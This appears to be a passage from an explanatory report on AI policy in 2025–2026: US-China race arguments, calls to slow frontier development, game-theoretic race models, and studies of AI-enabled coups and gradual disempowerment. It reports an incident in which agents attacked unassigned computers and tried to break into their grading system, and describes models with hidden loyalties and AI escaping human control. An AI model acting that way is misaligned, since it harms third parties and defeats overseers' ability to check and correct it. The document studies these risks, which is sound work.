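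An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the states lost less than they would have under the ban. New York's governor signed a law on the safety of frontier models later that month, and Congress was still debating federal rules at the end of 2026. The companies gained a president willing to sue on their side, but not the legal certainty they had wanted. To prepare for further fights over regulation, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had launched a political fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025, which raised more than $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund promised to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

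### The same fear as a reason for rules

Some of the strictest AI rules of the period also came from fear of China. The Biden administration's export controls on chips are the clearest example. Within weeks of R1's release, Texas, New York and other states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Even the Action Plan, which mostly opposed regulation, proposed checking where exported chips ended up, testing Chinese models for political bias, and screening customers who order synthetic DNA.

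Officials could cite competition with China as a reason either to sell it chips or to withhold them, and the Biden and Trump administrations differed partly because they disagreed about AGI. Transformer reports that senior Biden officials increasingly thought AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. On that view, every advanced chip that China lacked might help decide the outcome. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips widely. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that many of Washington's security experts objected when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

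This makes the race argument useful to almost any company. The AI Now Institute calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage. The dispute over chip sales showed that firms can use the argument to ask for tighter controls as well as fewer rules.

### Abiri's case against the trade

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the decision to give up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". The logic can be written as a condition. Suppose a rule delays American developers by *d* months, each month of lead is worth *v* to national security, and the rule prevents harm worth *h*. Dropping the rule makes the country safer only if

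*d* × *v* > *h*.

For example, if a testing rule causes a two-month delay and each month is worth 3 units, the rule is worth keeping if it prevents more than 6 units of harm. The three assumptions that Abiri rejects amount to claims that *d* and *v* are large and *h* is small. As further evidence that rivals catch up quickly, he notes that the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in two years, and that about two-thirds of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open. He thinks *h* is large because it includes cyberattacks and automated propaganda in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

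Abiri's title describes what happens when every country drops its safeguards to get ahead. None gains a lead, and all face more danger. Abiri sees a limited version of this in China, where regulators in July 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept the censorship and security reviews.

Rapid copying also weakens part of his own case. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable open-weight model six months later, American rules on biological risk may delay the danger by only six months. An American rule does the most good where the harm comes from American companies' products, or where China has similar rules. *v* also may not stay small if AI takes over AI research.

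Arbel and Tokson doubt that *v* will rise much. They argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, and that a leader's advances often help its rivals progress. For example, OpenAI kept the method behind its reasoning model o1 secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. They admit that some leads have lasted decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips. These technologies depend on factories and practical skill, which are harder to copy than software.

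### Who started the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the main case that the AI race is largely American. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, had warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target and mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy. The real race to AGI, they argued, was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

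A Transformer article, drawing on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, dates the American story about China's pursuit of AGI to 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article adds that China's main plan for adopting AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require.

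China's own 2017 plan shows that Americans did not invent the rivalry, so the evidence does not support calling the race a fiction. It supports a narrower claim, that Americans added the idea that the first to reach AGI wins everything.

Under the dominance doctrine described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, what matters is who first automates AI research. A company could do that without a national plan, so a country could also win the race without its government declaring one. ChatGPT did not come from an American government plan. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main objective, and DeepSeek matched o1 while Beijing's published plans were mostly about adoption. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the contest between the superpowers as a real race that is barely under control. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, quoted in *The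 three main doctrines*, thinks it plausible that AI will one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Both sides can therefore agree that China is capable and might pull ahead. They disagree about whether its government is now trying to reach AGI first, and on that question Ó hÉigeartaigh had the better evidence in 2025. But a legislator considering a safety rule needs to know how much it would slow American developers and whether Chinese developers would take advantage of the delay.

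### Europe's fear of dependence

European politicians made a similar argument, but usually about American companies. In November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted to protect two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

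The argument led only to concessions, as the final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models but set lighter duties for most open ones. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began selling Mistral's models through its cloud service. The partnership embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American technology.

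Europeans increasingly feared depending on foreign AI. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in September 2024 that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and that three American companies held more than 65 percent of Europe's cloud market. He counted the EU's digital rules among the burdens on European firms. The American government was also pressing for looser rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

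In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The delay would also benefit American companies, since the Act applies to anyone who sells AI in Europe.

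## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the question of China's lead

Until 2026, American AI companies had mostly cited competition with China to argue against restrictions on them. That September, the head of a leading company asked the whole industry to slow down, but only as far as competition with China allowed.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote online that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that the post had 172 million views within about a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon had described his colleagues' fears correctly. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more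 than 10 percent. Mok points out that even the best experts can offer only personal estimates of such a risk.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. There had also been an alarming accident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The accident is well documented, while the forecast is his own judgement. He proposed three steps:

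1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

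Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow AI development by itself. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, whom Musk had faced in court that spring, agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking for the tools to pace AI development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht notes that the companies had yet to agree on whether to limit the abilities of their models, the compute they use, or the share of that compute that goes to building new models instead of running existing ones.

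### Replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A day later he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). The quality of that safeguard would depend on who was president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails", but not at the expense of America's lead over China.

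Four days before the essay appeared, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had made the most extreme version of the race argument. If China pulled away in AI, he said, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 15 September he told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling America's closed models and that the country needed more open-source ones (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). More open models would help American firms win customers but would not stop copying, because a rival can download them. By the following day he was willing to discuss "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). In October he criticised alarmism without solutions, said that AI laboratories must take responsibility for their risks, and said the United States would propose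 an incident warning system with China (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

China's government objected to the essay for the opposite reason. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), saw a contradiction between seeking China's cooperation and trying to hold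 it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society similarly asked, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), what cooperation would look like while America restricted China's access to compute.

Beijing objected more to Amodei's plan than to the idea that AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster start on a system for managing AI's security risks. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington from 24 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. They planned a further exchange for November and, by the White House's account, agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk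 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The channel may stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it does not oblige either country to slow down.

In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, had predicted in September that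 Beijing might change its position as evidence of danger appeared in China's own models, and the essay fits that prediction. But American analysts in the 1960s wrongly treated approved Soviet articles as evidence of what the state would do. Limits on Chinese laboratories, or inspections of them, would be better evidence.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei accepted part of the race argument, though earlier speakers had cited China as a reason not to slow down at all. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei held that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies".

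Simple arithmetic shows how large the allowance is. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at normal speed. The Chinese then gain 1 − *r* months of progress every month, so the lead lasts

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

However gently the Americans slow down, they can delay their progress by no more than the length of their lead without falling behind China. If they have a six-month lead and slow to half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead lasts twelve months. They make six months' progress in that time, so they arrive six months later than they otherwise would have. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts twenty-four months, but the total delay is still six.

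The follower may also depend on the leader. If a share *d* of Chinese progress comes from copying American work, that share slows when the Americans do. Chinese developers then move at a speed of (1 − *d*) + *dr*, and the lead lasts

*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)) months.

| American speed | Six-month lead with no copying | Six-month lead when half of Chinese progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 24 months | 48 months |
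| Half of normal | 12 months | 24 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total delay at any of these speeds | 6 months | 12 months |

Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. A six-month lead is too short to allow that delay unless Chinese developers copy at least half of American developers' progress, and nobody has measured how much they copy. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, and Anthropic described a lead of that length in its favourable scenario for 2028, in which the United States enforces strict export controls. Amodei's requests about chips are therefore part of the same plan, because every month that export controls add to the lead is another month developers can spend on safety.

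The arithmetic assumes that both countries would normally move at the same speed. Parrack (2026) disputes this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At half speed it would still move at 95 percent of the Chinese pace, and a six-month lead would last ten years. Such a speed advantage is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, unless they copied a great deal or, as Parrack argues, compute is only now becoming such an advantage as AI takes over more of the research.

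Assuming that AI will progress at a constant speed is also odd when it may soon improve itself, because a short lead matters much more when progress accelerates. A lead can disappear immediately if a spy steals a finished model, and Parrack notes that laboratories are not on track to protect themselves from a hostile state. Leicht adds that some of the industry did not support pacing. If one American company continued at full speed, the country would keep its lead, but the other companies would have slowed for little gain in safety.

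China might also slow down. If Chinese developers reduced their speed to a fraction *q* and copied nothing, the lead would last *L* / (*q* − *r*) months. If they slowed as much as the Americans, it would never run out. A reliable agreement could therefore provide far more time than any lead, so the third step in Amodei's plan matters most, even though it is the hardest to carry out.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

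In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how competition affects caution. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus its safety, so more caution means slower progress. The team with the most progress builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

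A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by an amount *D*. The follower could still win by taking more risk, but that is worthwhile only if its own chance of success, *s*₂, would be worth more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking it, so *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The leader can match the follower's progress while being safer by *D*, so *s*₁ = *s*₂ + *D*. Together these give

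*s*₁ = *D* / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance doubles to 40 percent, and if it falls to 0.2 the leader can afford to be completely safe.

Amodei's condition corresponds to full enmity, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With less enmity, the same lead allows more caution because the follower has less reason to gamble. The follower's enmity is what matters in this calculation, so American caution would depend on how bad Chinese leaders thought an American victory would be for them. Export controls could therefore increase safety by extending the lead or reduce it by raising enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented,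 but they illustrate the disagreement between Amodei and his Chinese critics.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams can make disaster more likely, and, surprisingly, so can more information. Suppose two teams have full enmity and each has a random skill level between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any skill level, even its own, the winner's safety is 0.5. If both know everything, it averages only 0.33, because teams that know the race is close cut their safety to almost nothing. This is a reason for Amodei's evaluators not to tell competitors how close they are, but it is not an argument against having evaluators, since they would mainly check how careful a company was being.

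These results assume that the first AI ends the contest, so second place is worth little, and that the teams choose once and cannot make an agreement or check each other's work. The model also assumes that the teams agree about the danger. Trump, however, said the warnings concerned "things that won't happen", and a team that believes this will take more risk than the model predicts.

The most doubtful assumption is that caution always slows development. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that it had to notify more than 100 organisations because its agents had misbehaved. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is a good argument for ordinary care, but a less convincing one for the long delays that alignment research might need.

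### Would slowing down help Beijing?

Leavy (2026) called the plan *a gift to China* in the title of an article for UnHerd. Trump and Johnson raised much the same objection. Amodei's condition is meant to address it, but a government relying on that condition would have to know the size of its lead, and might discover too late that it had miscalculated.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. It also notes that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too. This is a good reply to people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing rules, but it does not show that American developers could safely work at half speed for a year.

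Parrack replies more convincingly that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many in its economy or defence. That might matter much more than a few months' difference in quality. But this depends on the United States keeping its compute advantage, and the Trump administration had been both loosening and tightening its chip controls.

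### Would it protect the leading companies?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not want Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to set its pace. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. He objects to letting the industry police itself. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the related point that Anthropic competes with the Chinese open models its proposals would hold back.

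Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on the rule. Limiting how fast any company may improve its models would preserve the existing order, with Anthropic near the top, while limiting only the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up. Amodei's interest in the first kind of rule is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule, though it does not make his warning false.

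David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. But such an agreement might break antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

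Mok thought the replies to Amodei came so quickly that they almost seemed coordinated. But public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a secret deal, and Amodei's essay treated coordination as something still to arrange. The subscribers do have a reasonable interest in the matter, because if competing companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would pay the same for less, whatever the companies' motives. In 1984, Congress relaxed antitrust law so that companies could do research together and catch up with Japan. A waiver for pacing would instead let companies do some of their research more slowly. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

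Some Chinese engineers also feared the concentration of power in American companies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a post on 13 September that spread widely in China. He expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, but thought other companies would end his career even if he stopped working on it. He also wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I don’t trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that". Altman had given Musk a very similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when he distrusted Google.

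### What counts as a lead

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the word "lead" is too vague to support the argument. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disable the other's weapons with a cyberattack. Such abilities can depend on more than AI, since AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers. To apply Amodei's condition, a government would therefore have to say which ability it was measuring, and might get a different allowance for each.

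Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects the Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI, and says they would threaten democracies even if they kept control.

Bauschard's other objection is harder to answer. Like Patell and Guest, he warns that a large American lead could frighten China into acting first, perhaps against Taiwan. The lead that would give developers time to work on safety could therefore cause a crisis. Amodei's plan relies mainly on keeping China behind until the two countries reach an agreement.

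### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he welcomed the new hotline with China. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wanted the law to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and to pace the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants pacing. Amodei still wanted strict export controls and called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

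The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, replied that this was a step in the right direction but too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so if he is right, no slowdown that Amodei would allow can be enough. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Neither can prove the other wrong, because nobody can reliably predict how long alignment research will take.

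Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China", a last resort close to Amodei's starting condition.

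## Could a small group use AI to take power?

The dispute over slowing AI was mostly about whether the United States or China would lead. A few people could also use AI to take power inside one country, including the country that leads. The fullest study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought.

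The argument that a small group could use AI to take power starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse him. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If machines could replace soldiers, officials and workers, someone plotting a coup would need far fewer supporters.

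Davidson and his colleagues did not think the AI of 2025 could do this. They were writing about systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons research and hacking, together with robots that could replace soldiers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

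A leader could replace soldiers or officials with AI that obeys only him. He might plausibly justify this by saying that a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and in a war the army might deploy the machines before anyone had settled that question. The leader may at first want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and only later misuse them to carry out a coup.

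AI could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the government or company using it but secretly serves someone else. Forethought considers senior executives of AI companies the most likely to arrange this, because they have the most control over how their models are built. Researchers have already made models that hide their aims until they can act on them. These demonstrations were crude, and in 2025 it would have been very hard to give a leading model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing. It will be easier if AI takes over the work of building AI, because fewer people will be involved.

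Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems much stronger than anyone else's. This could happen if one company pulled far ahead, if a government merged the leading companies into a single project, or if access narrowed within a company. Hundreds of researchers now need the newest models to do their jobs, but if AI replaced them, only the executives might still have access. Companies sometimes have good reasons to restrict a model. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, but this also meant that one company chose who could use it to defend themselves.

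The people best placed to attempt a coup are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers. Forethought thinks the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the rest, but serious even if several are about equal. The danger exists whether or not developers learn to make AI do what they intend. Developers who learn this can make AI serve one person. If they wrongly believe they have learned it, a coup might succeed, but the AI might later act against the coup's leader.

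### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a coup needs the help of *k* people, each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99ᵏ.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

On these assumptions, a thousand people are an excellent protection against a coup even if each of them is very obedient, but a plotter who replaced 990 of them with machines would remove nearly all of that protection.

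But people do not decide independently. Soldiers act partly on what they expect other soldiers to do, which is why coups often succeed by looking inevitable. Suppose that in nine coup attempts out of ten, the plotters seem certain to win and everyone obeys. In the tenth, each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing. Each person still refuses 1 percent of the time overall, but the chance that none of the thousand refuses is now 90 percent. If the plotters need only ten people, that chance rises only to 93 percent. So if refusals are closely linked, needing many people provides little protection, and replacing people with machines removes less of it. Linked decisions can also hurt the plotters, because one officer's public refusal may encourage others to refuse.

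Copies of the same AI model are likely to make even more closely correlated decisions than soldiers do, since they will mostly give the same answer to the same order. A thousand copies may therefore amount to only one check on a leader. This is a good argument for Forethought's advice that armed forces should use AI from several independent companies. If three models each had an even chance of refusing an illegal order, and each decided independently, the chance that all three obeyed would be 12.5 percent. It would be higher if the companies had trained their models in similar ways.

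The calculation also leaves out the plotters' opponents, who may use their own AI to uncover the plot or protect the systems it depends on.

A group that seizes power must also hold it. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country when the rest of the army did not intervene. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but the new government collapsed within days because officials would not work for it and workers went on a general strike. AI might make more difference to holding power than to seizing it, since a ruler with machines to run the ministries and factories could ignore a strike. 80,000 Hours adds that human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI might pursue a dictator's aims indefinitely. It also points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions in the world today, so someone who seized even the most powerful government would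 be far from controlling everything.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of spreading control among more people.

| Danger | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Train AI to follow the law; divide control of military AI among several officials |
| Hidden loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models and their training data; adopt security rules that bind senior executives too; buy military AI from several companies |
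| Exclusive access | Disclose what the strongest models can do; share access with legislators, auditors and others; avoid a single national project unless other risks require it |

A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards on the way to a coup, but Forethought argues that he could not abolish all of them alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy. This is a reasonable case for modest safeguards, but it is less reassuring about a determined ruler with broad support.

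It is hard to prevent a coup by training AI to follow the law. The law may be unclear in the kind of crisis that leads to a coup, and some useful preparations for one may be legal. Today's models are also far from dependable. Those that Martorell and colleagues tested failed to refuse most requests to help take power from a whole society. Very strict rules would make AI less useful and give a leader a good excuse to remove the rules.

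### Losing power without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens influence governments and companies in two ways. They vote, strike and choose what to buy. Governments and companies also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

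AI could gradually weaken people's power over their government through decisions that are each sensible. Companies replace workers with cheaper machines, so more of the country's income goes to the machines' owners. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. It automates the police and the army, partly because rival countries are doing so. It also uses AI to draft and apply its laws, which become harder for people to understand. Public services may improve throughout, and anyone who refuses to take part loses business or influence to those who don't. In the end people may still vote, and may even be richer than before, but politicians will have little reason to fear them and may no longer understand the systems they nominally direct.

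The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. These states tend to be less accountable, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong when such income begins may survive it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed them. Forethought's audits would not help much either, because nobody would be hiding anything. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions people still make, but admit that no one has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

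### An economist's worst case

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho also thinks people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about "who controls those who control the AI". *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which three developments make AI's effects much larger than those of earlier machines.

In the first, AI companies become very large and closely tied to the state. Governments that fear China and badly want economic growth lend them money, relax rules for them and protect them from competitors and spies. The companies use this help to buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI. They could then pressure another firm, or even another country, by cutting off its access. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more of them need support. The government then has to bargain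 with AI companies for revenue, which gives the companies a say in how it spends the money.

The second development is the end of what Carvalho calls mutual dependency. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. If AI and robots did the work, strikes would not hurt elites, who would have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. In the third development, people see little point in learning skills that machines already have, and so become even easier to replace.

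Carvalho presents all this as an extreme possibility. He thought the first development had become less likely after DeepSeek released R1, because companies would have much less market power if anyone could run a powerful model cheaply. The other two developments do not depend on market power, because a country could have hundreds of competing AI companies and still not need most of its workers.

His own account of pensions is a reason to doubt the second development. He writes that rich countries cannot afford their welfare states but cannot dismantle them because of the political consequences. Retired people cannot threaten production, yet they have defended their incomes, largely by voting. Elections can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs, as long as votes still decide who governs.

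### Amodei's ranking

In January 2026 Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked those who might misuse AI to take or keep power. He considered how much access they had to AI, how much political power they started with, and whether they had a history of repression. From most to least worrying, he listed:

1. the Chinese Communist Party;
2. democracies with leading AI industries;
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres;
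4. AI companies.

Amodei put China first because it is strong in AI and has an autocratic government that already uses the technology for surveillance. Democracies have laws against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but he feared that a government could get around those laws with AI tools that need only a handful of operators. The third group could not develop frontier models, but it could seize data centres that foreign companies had built. AI companies have the computers, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with many millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei admitted that including them was awkward for him.

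Forethought put the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters. The two lists differ partly because they cover different things. A ruling party can use AI for repression or conquest without a coup, so China matters more in Amodei's list. He also runs one of the companies he ranked last, which is a reason to want a second opinion. But he has said in an interview that he was uncomfortable with the concentration of power in his industry, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

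### How experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which experts rated 24 risks, including the centralisation of power. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies would adopt practical, affordable ones.

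| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

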